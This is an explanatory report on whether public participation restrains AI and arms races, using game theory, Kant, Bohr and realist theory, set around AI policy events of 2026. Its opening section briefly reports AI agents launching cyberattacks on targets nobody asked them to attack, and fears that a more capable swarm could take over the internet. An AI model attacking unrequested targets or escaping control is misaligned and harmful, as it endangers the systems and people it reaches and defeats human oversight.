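# Does Participatory Governance of Technology Restrain Races for Military and Economic Dominance?

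## What participatory governance and a race for dominance are

Participatory governance of technology means arrangements that let people outside a government's executive or a company's management learn about decisions on a technology, have a voice in them or vote on them. A race for dominance is a contest in which each side speeds up or builds up in order to hold a decisive military or market lead over the others. Political theorists, scientists and technologists disagree about whether participatory governance restrains such races. Their disagreement became an issue in American politics in September 2026.

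On 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow, but not halt, improvements in its models' capabilities. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. The first was that AI systems had been speeding up the development of their successors since about the summer. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's software agents had launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

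Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, rivals who seldom agree, backed the call the same day, all within nine hours of Amodei's essay, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Most Americans leaned the same way. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls from 2026, in which between 55 and 77 per cent wanted a slower pace or thought AI was moving too fast. President Donald Trump refused the next day, telling reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it there "because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reported this remark and his view that "negative forces" were behind the warnings.

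On 29 September, Trump hosted the AI industry's leaders and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a page of voluntary commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, self-policing and projecting optimism.

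Most of the public and the heads of the leading firms said they wanted a slower race, but the president would not slow it. The executives may have been acting out of self-interest. Berkowitz suggested that publicly embracing safety might be their only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race it proposed to slow. The same doubt does not apply to the public, whose wishes had no more effect on the president. It is unclear whether the race would have slowed if the people who wanted it slower had held real power over it. Their lack of power may have been the whole problem. But China's programme might have forced the same choice on anyone in power, or a more powerful public might have demanded more speed once it became frightened of China.

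### Four steps of participation

"Participation" can mean anything from reading a press release to casting a binding vote, so claims about its effects are hard to test until someone says how much power the participants have. The American planner Sherry Arnstein made this point in 1969 with a ladder of eight rungs, from manipulation up to citizen control. This report uses a simpler version with four steps.

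The lowest level of participation is being informed. In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted report on the risks of its models, which Amodei presented in his essay as part of the company's effort to inform the public. Readers learn some of what the company fears, but the company chooses what to disclose, and readers gain no power beyond what they can do with the knowledge as voters, customers or employees.

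Consultation lets people respond to decision-makers as well as hear from them. The Trump administration received more than 10,000 comments after inviting them for its AI Action Plan of July 2025. In the plan, it promised further requests for information, which are official invitations to send in views. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's briefing for industry, advised businesses to watch for these requests as a chance to influence the details. Only the details were still open, because the administration had already decided to race and had titled the plan "Winning the AI Race". Consultation often happens after the main decision has been made, and organisations with lawyers to watch for the invitations are well placed to respond.

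In deliberation, people hear evidence, question experts and argue with one another before they reach a view. Denmark's Board of Technology, which advised parliament, held its first consensus conference in 1987, on gene technology in industry and farming. A small panel of lay people questioned specialists over several days and wrote a report for parliament, which legislators were free to ignore. A citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen from the population by lot, is usually advisory too, although a government can promise in advance to act on its recommendations.

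At the highest step, the public has a decision right, meaning formal power to stop, fund or change a programme rather than just comment on it. Austrian voters had this power in November 1978, when they voted on whether to open a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. The government wanted it open, but the noes won by fewer than 30,000 votes out of more than three million, and the plant has never run. The case shows that a decision right can stop an expensive technology even after the state has spent money on it. It provides little evidence about races, because no rival stood to gain a decisive lead over Austria if the reactor stayed idle.

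Participation is easy to confuse with electoral democracy, among other things. Voters choose officeholders, who then decide on thousands of matters, and an elected government can keep a technology hidden from the public. In January 1947, Clement Attlee's cabinet committee decided, without telling Parliament, to build a British atomic bomb. An election can become a means of participation when a technology is on the ballot or prominent in the campaign, as AI was in the 2026 midterms, but even then a vote for a candidate covers every other issue as well as AI.

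Open-source release also differs from participatory governance. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves, outsiders can run and alter the model, but they get no say over whether the company builds the next one. Expert regulation gives power to people because of what they know. Evaluators with employee-like access, which Amodei promised and Altman then matched, may catch a company breaking its commitments without any member of the public taking part. Experts can support participation by publishing what they find, and citizens can appoint experts or overrule them. But Karpf's question about Amodei's plan was who should set the pace, which is separate from how competently anyone sets it.

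The definition includes employees below management. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay Landemore (2026) wrote with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, mentions more than 1,300 staff of leading AI companies who called on Washington to back an international slowdown. Although they build the technology, they were not among the people deciding whether to slow down.

### Security, dominance and the dilemma between them

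Two countries are racing to develop a technology when each sets its pace by the other's because it wants to be ahead. Countries may also both invest heavily in a technology without racing, because they want benefits such as cheaper medicine or faster trains.

A player's reason for wanting to be ahead matters a great deal. A state that seeks security wants to be safe from attack and coercion and could in principle live with a rival of equal strength, while a state that seeks dominance wants to be able to impose its will and would see equality as a failure. Firms divide in the same way. One company may spend heavily because it fears losing its customers and funding, and would be relieved if everybody spent less. Another wants a lead that no competitor can close. A useful test is whether the player would accept parity if it were sure the parity was real.

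Few public statements clearly pass or fail that test. Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" is the language of dominance. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, told interviewers that losing the American edge over China would be a threat to national security. That sounds defensive, but it is hard to see how China could feel secure while the edge lasts. Amodei wanted a slowdown no larger than the American lead, since a larger one would let Chinese projects "pull ahead". He presents this as protection from an authoritarian rival, but it is also a plan for staying ahead. Companies' motives are just as mixed. Basu reported that Anthropic, in its leaked share prospectus, described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its technology.

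Players who want only security can still end up in a race. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma. The steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe and prompt it to respond. Suppose the United States builds an AI system that finds flaws in software, and means to use it to repair American power grids. The same system can find flaws in Chinese grids. Chinese planners can see roughly what the system can do but not what Americans intend, and those intentions may change with the next president, so they build their own. American planners take the Chinese system, which has the same double use, as proof that they were right to worry, and build a stronger one.

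Robert Jervis, another political scientist, argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when observers cannot tell offensive tools from defensive ones. It eases when the two are easy to tell apart, like a bomber and a fortress. Software that can both patch systems and break into them meets the second condition for a severe dilemma, because the same tool serves attack and defence.

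Because of the dilemma, a public that cares only about its own safety and does not want supremacy may still vote for every round of the build-up.

### Two games

Game theorists simplify such situations into a table of choices and payoffs. Two players, A and B, which may be states or firms, each choose either to restrain themselves or to race. Each cell below lists A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better. The first table is a prisoner's dilemma.

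| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3. Better information does not help, because A would race even if it knew for certain that B would hold back, and its incentive to race would be stronger.

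With different payoffs, the situation becomes a stag hunt. The name comes from a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now both players do best when both hold back, better even than racing alone. If B holds back, A gets 4 by holding back too and 3 by racing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing too and 0 by holding back. Both holding back and both racing are therefore stable outcomes. Which one the players reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

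Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B restraining itself. Restraint then gives A an expected payoff of 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*), or 4*p*, and racing gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint does at least as well when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* ≥ 2/3. At exactly two thirds A is indifferent, and below that A races, although it would much prefer that nobody did. A player with no idea what its rival will do, who puts the chance at one half, expects 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing, so it races.

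The two-thirds figure depends on these payoffs. If being left behind were a disaster worth −4 instead of 0, A would need to be six-sevenths sure that B would hold back. If racing alone were so dangerous that it paid only 1, A would need to be only two-fifths sure. Fear of a rival's victory therefore increases the confidence A needs before it holds back, while fear of the technology reduces it.

Landemore argues that the AI race is two stag hunts, one among the companies and one between Washington and Beijing, so the players need assurance about one another more than coercion. Her case depends on the premise that a temporary lead "might ruin everyone, the leader included". A player who accepts this premise has the preferences in the second table. One who thinks the dangers are exaggerated and the prize is enormous has those in the first table, and Trump's remarks in Ireland fit this view better.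 One such player is enough to prevent cooperation, because a partner who knows that the other will race does best to race as well.

There was little confidence even between two willing partners in September 2026, and Berkowitz saw no comparable change of heart in China. The United States and China did set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents that month, and Amodei (2026) applauded it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The hotline may raise *p* a little, but neither government can use it to check how fast the other is going.

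In a stag hunt, public participation could help by making a country's restraint more visible and harder to reverse, so that its rival's *p* rises above the threshold. In a prisoner's dilemma, participation has to change the payoffs. Suppose voters punish a leader who races, which lowers the leader's payoff from racing by 3 points. Racing alone then yields 2 and joint racing yields −2, so restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does. But if only A's voters do this, A holds back and B races, so A gets 0 and B gets 5.

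### What it would mean to constrain a race

People who say that the public can constrain a race may mean any of four results. The most obvious is a slower pace. Amodei demanded this in September, and in the November essay the demand became a proposal for a law setting speed limits on self-improving AI.

A smaller build-up means fewer missiles, chips or data centres. Superville and Tang reported that many American communities were trying to block data centres in 2026, amid worries about farmland, water and electricity bills. If a community wins, the developer may build in the next county instead, leaving the national total unchanged. Limits on one kind of equipment can also lead rivals to build more of another. The American-Soviet agreement of 1972 froze the number of long-range missile launchers, and both sides went on to fit more warheads to each missile.

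Safer conduct is a third result, and the White House Accord shows how far it can diverge from the other two. The signatories accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but did not promise to slow down or spend less.

The last and most demanding result is for a player to stop seeking a decisive lead. Neither Trump nor Amodei offered to do so in 2026. In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not be the first to build it. If the public forces a company to accept auditors, the company's conduct becomes safer, perhaps much safer, but it may still pursue a decisive lead at the same speed.

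## The view that participation restrains races

People who expect participation to restrain a race usually reason in several steps. Those who would bear the burdens of a race are more cautious than those who would profit from it, so a country becomes more cautious when the first group gains power. Open debate helps that group recognise exaggerated threats. Openness towards the rival removes much of the fear that makes both sides arm, and a public commitment gives the rival some reason to expect restraint to last. The argument combines ideas from an eighteenth-century philosopher, a political scientist, a physicist and two present-day advocates of citizens' assemblies, none of whom set out all of it.

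### Who pays and who profits

Immanuel Kant, in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), argued that citizens would be "very cautious in commencing such a poor game" if war required their consent, because they would have to fight it, pay for it, repair the damage and carry the debt afterwards. He thought a ruler who treats the state as private property could start a war for trivial reasons, because he would not have to give up anything, even hunting or good dinners.

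Kant also described an arms race in which standing armies alarm neighbouring states, which then enlarge their own without limit. Eventually the upkeep becomes a heavier burden than a short war, and a state attacks to end the expense. He objected to war loans because credit makes fighting easy for rulers who are already inclined to it. On this reasoning, how cautious the public is depends on how soon it has to pay. Private investors have paid for much of the AI race, so taxpayers may not yet have borne the costs that would make them cautious.

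Kant recommended a republic, by which he meant representative government with the legislature separate from the executive. He thought direct democracy was a form of despotism, because the same majority makes the decisions and carries them out. His argument therefore supports binding power over the executive, such as a legislature's power to refuse a war. It gives little reason to expect much from consultation, since a ruler can listen to objections and go to war anyway.

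Critics of the AI companies reason in a similar way. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objected to Sam Altman's remark that people should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers them. Austin replied that most people would refuse this trade if asked, and that nobody had elected Altman to make it. But most people would share in the benefits too, so whether they would refuse depends on how large their shares of the benefits and harms are.

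The economists Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli modeled war using those shares in *Political Bias and War* (2007). They define a country's political bias, *B*, as its decision-maker's share of the gains divided by his or her share of the costs. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs a war as the whole country would, and one with a bias above 1 gives the gains too much weight.

The same ratio applies to an arms programme. Suppose a programme costs a country 100 and yields 80, and the leader takes 30 per cent of the gains and bears 10 per cent of the costs. The leader's bias is 30/10, or 3.

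| | Gains | Costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader** | 24 | 10 | +14 |
| **Everyone else** | 56 | 90 | −34 |
| **Whole country** | 80 | 100 | −20 |

The leader goes ahead, though everyone else would refuse. With these totals, any leader whose bias exceeds 100/80, or 1.25, would approve the programme. Participation could stop it if the other citizens had the right to decide and voted no, or if they could threaten the leader with a loss worth more than 14, such as defeat at the next election.

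The public would be too cautious if the programme yielded 120. The country would gain 20 overall, but everyone except the leader would receive 84 and pay 90, so they would still refuse. They would approve only if the yield rose above about 129. People who bear most of the costs but receive a smaller share of the gains are also biased, in the opposite direction from the leader. A fairer division of the gains would correct both biases, which is one reason advocates of participation care about who profits from a technology as well as who controls it.

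There is some direct evidence that personal costs change how politicians vote. *No Kin In The Game* (McGuirk, Hilger and Miller) compares members of the US Congress with draft-age sons to those with draft-age daughters during the wars of the twentieth century. Those with sons were less likely to vote for conscription, and their support recovered once their sons were too old for the draft. I do not expect an effect this clear in an AI race, where the costs are less certain and do not single out particular families.

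The full war model adds a rival. Let *H* be the home country's wealth, *R* the rival's wealth and *q* the home country's chance of winning. War destroys a fraction *C* of each side's wealth, and the winner takes a fraction *G* of the loser's. The home leader wants war when

*B* × *q* × *G* × *R* > [*C* + (1 − *q*) × *G*] × *H*

The left side is the expected spoils, weighted by the leader's bias, and the right side is the expected loss. In one of Jackson and Morelli's examples, each country has wealth of 100, the odds are even, *C* is 0.1 and *G* is 0.4. The left side comes to 20*B* and the right side to 30, so the leader attacks only if *B* is above 1.5. An unbiased leader compares 20 with 30 and stays at peace.

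Jackson and Morelli called one result of this model the "unbiased peace". Two countries with unbiased leaders never fight if one can pay the other to keep the peace and the recipient can commit to keeping it. War destroys wealth, so some payment always leaves both countries better off than fighting. They stressed that peace depends on the absence of bias, and that democracy helps only as far as it reduces bias. Elected leaders can be as biased as generals if they expect a war to win votes.

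In their model, citizens may also do better with a hawk in charge, which is awkward for the Kantian view. In the same example, a leader with a bias of 3 can extract a payment of 10 from a country whose leader is unbiased, so the hawk's citizens end up with 110 instead of 100. If both countries choose such a leader, they fight, and each loses 10 on average. A public that wants peace can therefore have a good reason to elect someone who seems ready for war. Caution at home may also not be enough to keep the peace, because even two unbiased leaders may fight if neither country can bind itself to a bargain.

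### Debate and exaggerated threats

Cautious citizens will still support a race if they believe the alternative is defeat. In *Myths of Empire*, the political scientist Jack Snyder (1991) tried to explain why great powers so often expand beyond what their security requires. He compared Germany, Japan, Victorian Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States during the Cold War, and traced much of their overexpansion to coalitions of narrow interests that traded favours, a practice known as logrolling.

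Logrolling can produce a policy that hardly anyone wants. Suppose the army, the navy and the steel industry each want a programme worth 10 to themselves. Each programme costs the country 20, of which each of the three groups pays 2 and the general public pays 14. No group would support another's programme by itself, since it would pay 2 and gain nothing. But if they agree to support all three, each group gains 10 and pays 6. The public pays 42, and the country spends 60 to get benefits worth 30.

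Imperial Germany was Snyder's leading case. Heavy industry and the navy wanted a battle fleet, while the great landowners wanted tariffs on imported grain, and each side accepted the other's demand. The fleet antagonised Britain and the tariffs antagonised Russia, so Germany made more enemies than either group had intended.

Such a coalition has to justify its programme to the people who pay for it. *China & Snyder's "Myths of Empire" (1)*, a post about the theory on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, explains that the public does not really want to follow the militarists into risky expansion, so the militarists promote an ideology of persecution and encirclement. These stories, Snyder's "myths of empire", are a form of threat inflation. They can outlast the people who invented them, because later leaders come to believe them or cannot abandon them without breaking up the coalition.

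Snyder expected democracies to do better because they spread power among more interests. Taxpayers have representatives in the bargaining, and opposition politicians can gain by exposing a bad argument. But he expected only a difference of degree. His cases of logrolling include the Cold War consensus in the United States, a democracy, where some factions put Europe first and others Asia. Debate may correct a myth only after the myth has harmed the country for years.

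The claim "If we slow down, China wins" most needs this kind of scrutiny in the AI race. According to Landemore and Tang, American laboratories and officials use it as their main argument against binding regulation. The companies gain if people believe it, which is a reason to check it but doesn't prove it false. A well-informed citizens' assembly might conclude that China is close behind and the threat is real. Open debate restrains a race only if the danger has been overstated, and citizens can judge that only if someone tells them what the rival is doing.

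### Bohr's open world

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, thought governments should be open with one another. He joined the Allied atomic project after escaping from occupied Denmark in 1943, and soon began to worry about the arms race that would follow the war. Bohr (1950), in *Open Letter to the United Nations*, made public the arguments he had put to American leaders in 1944, 1945 and 1948.

Bohr observed that fear of being left behind had driven several countries to explore atomic weapons in secret. A rival cannot tell whether a secret programme is small or large, so it has to prepare for the worst. Bohr also doubted that a lead was worth much, because he expected production to become simpler and other industrial nations to learn it. He wrote that "any temporary advantage, however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace".

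As a remedy, he wanted universal access to scientific information and international control over every major technical enterprise, including military ones. He thought inspectors could maintain this control over atomic weapons because making the active materials required special efforts that would be hard to hide. An expert committee would follow new discoveries and adjust the controls.

Bohr thought the country in the lead should make the offer, since it had the most information to give. He wanted the offer made before the weapon was finished, because afterwards it would look like coercion, which no great nation could be expected to accept. He met President Roosevelt in August 1944 to make this case. In September, Roosevelt and Churchill decided to keep the project secret and ordered inquiries into Bohr, in case he leaked information to the Russians.

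By 1948 Bohr was arguing that an offer of mutual openness would help even if Moscow refused it. The offer would show that the United States was prepared to live under such an arrangement, and it would encourage supporters of cooperation everywhere. A government that refused would in effect be confessing that its cause could not bear inspection. This last claim seems weak. Bohr himself acknowledged that openness would demand greater changes from countries that had developed in seclusion. A dictatorship might refuse openness to protect its hold on its own people, even if it wanted to stop racing, so a refusal reveals less about its military aims than Bohr hoped.

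Bohr relied on private persuasion for most of this period and turned to the public after it failed. The letter ends with an appeal to supporters in all countries to build public demand for an open world. Bohr thought nations need knowledge of one another to cooperate, just as citizens need public knowledge to pursue their common welfare. Domestic participation also brings some international transparency, because a government can seldom tell millions of its own citizens about a programme without its rivals learning of it.

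Kant thought that a state's accumulated treasure would look to its neighbours like preparation for war, and that they would be forced to attack early if they could easily find out how large it was. A rival that can see exactly how far behind it has fallen may likewise decide to act while it still can.

### Reassuring the rival

Knowing what a country is doing today does not assure others of what it will do next year. Landemore and Tang want to provide that assurance in both of their stag hunts. They see the two as linked because the international race gives companies their best excuse for refusing limits, so ending it would weaken the companies' case for racing at home.

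Landemore and Tang call for verification and for a witness whom all parties believe. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit could provide some of the verification. But the companies hire these evaluators and define the risk thresholds the evaluators apply, so the resulting reports cannot reassure a competing company, let alone a foreign government. As the witness, Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that reflects the world's population and is independent of the companies and governments.

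Why should a public commitment be more convincing than a private one? A worked example helps. Suppose Chinese planners think there is a 40 per cent chance that the United States will restrain itself, and need to be two-thirds sure before they do the same, as in the stag hunt with the payoffs given earlier. Washington then passes a limit into law after open hearings and admits inspectors. The planners believe that a sincere government would do this 90 per cent of the time, and an insincere one 30 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives their new estimate:

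(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.36 / 0.54 = 2/3

That is just enough. If Washington had issued only a press release, the estimate would have stayed at 40 per cent, because an insincere government would issue one as readily as a sincere one. The commitment reassures the planners because it is harder for an insincere government to make. The political scientist James Fearon gave one reason in 1994, writing about threats in international crises: leaders who back down from a public commitment suffer politically at home, and probably suffer more where voters can remove them.

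The argument works less well for China, because Chinese voters cannot remove their leaders. A global assembly might help by putting outside pressure on both the American and Chinese governments. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore proposed a worldwide public consultation leading to a constitution for AI. No court would enforce it, but a state that flouted it would damage its reputation and might lose access to joint safety research or chip supplies. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and concedes that many signatories violate that declaration daily. Losing access to chips would also do far more harm to a country that depends on others for them than to the United States.

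Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, want a permanent global assembly for a related reason. They think power over AI lies at the global level, beyond the reach of national regulators, who mostly respond to harms after they occur. They acknowledge that the anti-nuclear movement is a limited guide, because AI moves faster than nuclear weapons did, states control less of it, and hundreds of millions of people already enjoy using it.

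All of this assumes that governments would prefer joint restraint if they could trust each other. The legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If they are right about the payoffs but leaders in either country disagree, those leaders must be persuaded that joint restraint serves their interests before reassurance about the other side can help.

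### Power over companies

Companies also have a gap between those who profit and those who bear the losses. Founders and investors keep much of the gain from a successful product, while limited liability caps shareholders' losses at what they invested. If the product causes a disaster, other people bear the remaining losses. In Jackson and Morelli's terms, the company's bias can be well above 1 even if everyone who works there is conscientious.

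In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson drew on about a thousand years of history to argue that what a technology does for most people depends on who has the power to direct it. Medieval mills raised output, but lords and the Church took most of the gain. British factory workers' pay rose little during the first decades of industrialisation, and their position improved markedly only later in the nineteenth century, as unions and a wider franchise gave them more power. Acemoglu and Johnson use the term "countervailing power" for organised groups strong enough to make owners and rulers take account of them.

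Acemoglu and Johnson argue that countervailing power affects which machines people build as well as how the proceeds are shared. An employer who can dismiss workers freely has a strong reason to buy machines that replace them, while a strong union gives an employer more reason to invest in machines that make workers more productive. Acemoglu and Johnson want similar pressure to steer AI away from surveillance and automation and towards tools that help people work. They point to renewable energy, where campaigners changed public opinion, governments followed with subsidies and rules, and companies then put their research money into cleaner technology.

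This argument strongly supports the claim that countervailing power can change a technology's direction, but gives less support to the claim that it can slow the technology's development. If unions persuaded two companies to build tools for workers, the companies could still race to dominate the market for those tools. Countervailing power would restrain the race only if the groups holding it used it to do so, by bargaining over release dates or spending as well as jobs.

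Some campaigners think the public must hold power over AI. One Project's *How to Make AI* describes AI as serving whoever pays for it, and compares it with railways, broadcasting and the internet, whose governance industry captured. It proposes that the public set the rules, because companies now set them, or lobbyists do through a political process they have learned to control.

Executives often reply that more participation would mean less progress, and that a company which accepted it would fall behind. The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that develops new ways of governing technology, disputes the premise. Its founding document describes a "trilemma" in which people assume that they must give up progress, participation or safety:

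| Approach | What it gives up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Capitalist acceleration** | Safety | Start-ups competing to grow as fast as possible |
| **Authoritarian technocracy** | Participation | Mass surveillance to prevent catastrophe |
| **Shared stagnation** | Progress | Calls to halt investment in technology |

The Project hopes to find a fourth path by improving the institutions that make decisions. It proposes better ways to find out what large groups want, such as online deliberation and citizens' assemblies, and new kinds of company that cap investors' returns. A cap would reduce the bias directly, because investors would gain less from a risky success. The Project accepts that some trade-offs will remain, and wants people to settle them with evidence about outcomes instead of assuming them.

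In one small demonstration of the idea, the Project and Anthropic gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans in 2023 and trained a model on them. Landemore reports that in some areas its outputs were less biased than those of the model trained on the company's own principles. But the participants had no say over how fast Anthropic built its next model.

The Project also differs from people who want participation to slow AI down. It counts stagnation as a failure and argues to companies that they can involve the public without falling behind. If that is true, companies have less to fear from participation, but participation may also do less to slow them. The fourth path leads most naturally to safer conduct, and perhaps to a race that matters less because more people share the gains.

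### Where the chain could break

This argument needs all four steps to work, which is less likely than any one of them working. If caution, honest debate, openness and reassurance each had an independent 80 per cent chance of working as described, all four would work about 41 per cent of the time. Partial success could still be worthwhile, since caution and debate alone might slow one country, although its rival could then pull ahead.

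Different evidence bears on each link. Opinion polls can show whether the people who would pay for a race are as cautious as Kant supposed, and comparisons between more and less democratic states can show whether that caution reduces arms spending and war. The hardest test of Snyder's hope that debate corrects exaggerated claims about threats is the history of weapons races in which the public took part. Bohr's view can be tested against what happened when states revealed their capabilities or admitted inspectors. Landemore and Tang's argument depends on whether rivals have matched one side's restraint. How AI companies respond to pressure from employees, customers and voters will show whether countervailing power can slow a commercial race or only change what the companies build.

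## The view that rivalry overrides what the public wants

Structural realists, a group of international relations theorists, look for the causes of a race in the relations between states, while people who expect participation to restrain it look inside countries and companies. If the realists are right, a cautious public cannot make its country safe by holding back, because the danger comes from a rival it does not control.

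### A world without a referee

Kenneth Waltz, who founded the school, accepted in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* that democracies rarely fight one another but thought this a weak basis for peace. Even if every state became democratic, he argued, there would still be no authority above them, so a state "cannot be sure that today's friend will not be tomorrow's enemy". Realists call this lack of a higher authority anarchy, a term they do not use to mean disorder. Waltz found support in Kant, who wrote that a powerful neighbour can injure a weaker country merely by being more powerful.

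John Mearsheimer drew a harsher conclusion. Mearsheimer, in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, argued that treaties and international bodies do little to keep the peace, partly because states care about gaining more than their rivals as well as about gaining at all. A set of university lecture notes, *Chapter 5 Institutions (Week 5)*, lists the five assumptions behind his theory:

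1. No authority stands above states.
2. States are capable of using force.
3. No state can be certain that another will not use force against it.
4. States want to survive and keep their sovereignty.
5. States are rational.

Mearsheimer infers that states fear one another, rely on themselves and try to maximise their power relative to others. An argument for racing to build advanced AI also needs the premises that the technology would give its first owner a decisive advantage and that coming second is more dangerous than racing.

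Voters have no role in this reasoning. They can make their own government's intentions more peaceful, but the security dilemma leads the rival to arm anyway, and their government must then match it.

Waltz and Mearsheimer disagree about how much power is enough. Waltz, a defensive realist, thought states mainly want to be secure and so could accept parity. Mearsheimer, an offensive realist, thinks a state is safest when it is much stronger than all others, so it would keep racing even if its rival stopped.

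Some realists go further. Craig (2025) describes a structural realist view that moral considerations "can have no effect". Waltz's own examples suggest otherwise. He cites the British prime minister Stanley Baldwin, who said his party would have lost the next election if he had called in 1935 for rearmament against Germany. On this account, voters did restrain their government, though Waltz thinks they should not have, because Germany was arming. Like Snyder, he also blames Imperial Germany's domestic interests for policies that frightened both Britain and Russia. If domestic interests can make a country arm more than its safety requires, a change in who holds power at home might make it arm less. These cases suggest that states have some choice even within what Mearsheimer (2026) calls, in the title of his article, *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*.

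### "If we slow down, China wins"

American officials have turned the realist argument into a case against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) traces this case through speeches, hearings and companies' letters to the government. In January 2025 Trump ordered an action plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The plan, which the White House published that July, described a race whose winner would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. It recommended removing rules that slowed AI companies and steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome regulations. A state could therefore lose funding for adopting strict rules that its voters wanted. In May 2025 the House of Representatives had passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which never became law. Its supporters warned that without it the United States would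 lose to China.

Trump was still making this argument in September 2026, when he refused to slow the AI race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) presents his remarks as part of an American story about a race with China.

China's leaders sometimes talk the same way. Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. In 2023 Chinese regulators dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance, though they kept security assessments and strict content controls. A realist would expect this resemblance between a democracy and a one-party state. But Abiri cautions that outsiders have to infer Beijing's motives from public messages and revisions to its rules.

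Abiri rejects three assumptions that a government makes when it gives up safety rules to win: that a burst of speed will produce a lasting lead, that rules slow developers enough to matter, and that arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

To dispute the claim that a lead would last, he cites a ranking based on users' votes between chatbots. In it, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. He also argues that clear rules can help innovation by reducing uncertainty, though much of the research behind this claim concerns environmental regulation. On security, he expects rivals to acquire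 the same capabilities within months, while weaker safeguards leave everyone more exposed to cyberattacks, biological weapons and eventually AI that nobody can control.

The shrinking gap also supports the realist's argument. If enormous advantages in money and computing produced such a small lead, even a short American pause might have ended it. The figures stop in early 2025, and the gap may be wider in military uses or unreleased models than on a chatbot ranking. Abiri himself accepts that the bargain might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive strategic benefits. People who expect AI to speed up its own development think it could.

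A realist can also accept Abiri's point about rules and keep racing. If safety rules slow a country only a little, its government should adopt them and still try to win. His argument is therefore a stronger case for safer conduct than for a slower pace.

Other critics doubt that China would race ahead if America slowed. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls this belief one of the biggest misunderstandings about AI in the two countries. Rendall and colleagues see no sign of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and say China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They add that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has let Nvidia sell some powerful chips to China. But they fear China may start racing if it comes to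 believe the United States already is.

Realists would reply that China's present intentions don't matter because it could change them quickly. But the same argument would apply to any country able to do harm, and the political scientist Alexander Wendt observed in 1995 that five hundred British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones. Governments do judge intentions, however uncertainly, and they do not try to match every country that could hurt them.

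### Companies that cannot afford to stop

A company's managers can make a similar argument about customers and investors. Suppose an AI developer spends $10 billion a year, mostly on computing it has already contracted to buy. It takes in $8 billion in revenue and raises the other $2 billion from investors. It then stops releasing better models for a year, and customers who bring in a quarter of its revenue move to a competitor. Its shortfall doubles to $4 billion just as investors have less reason to expect growth. The managers may sincerely want the whole industry to slow down but still be afraid to go first.

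However, companies in one country do have an authority above them. A government can impose the same limit on every developer and on foreign models sold there, so none of them would lose domestic customers to a less cautious rival. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that regulation can sometimes stop companies from competing by cutting corners on safety, but that this is much harder beyond a state's borders.

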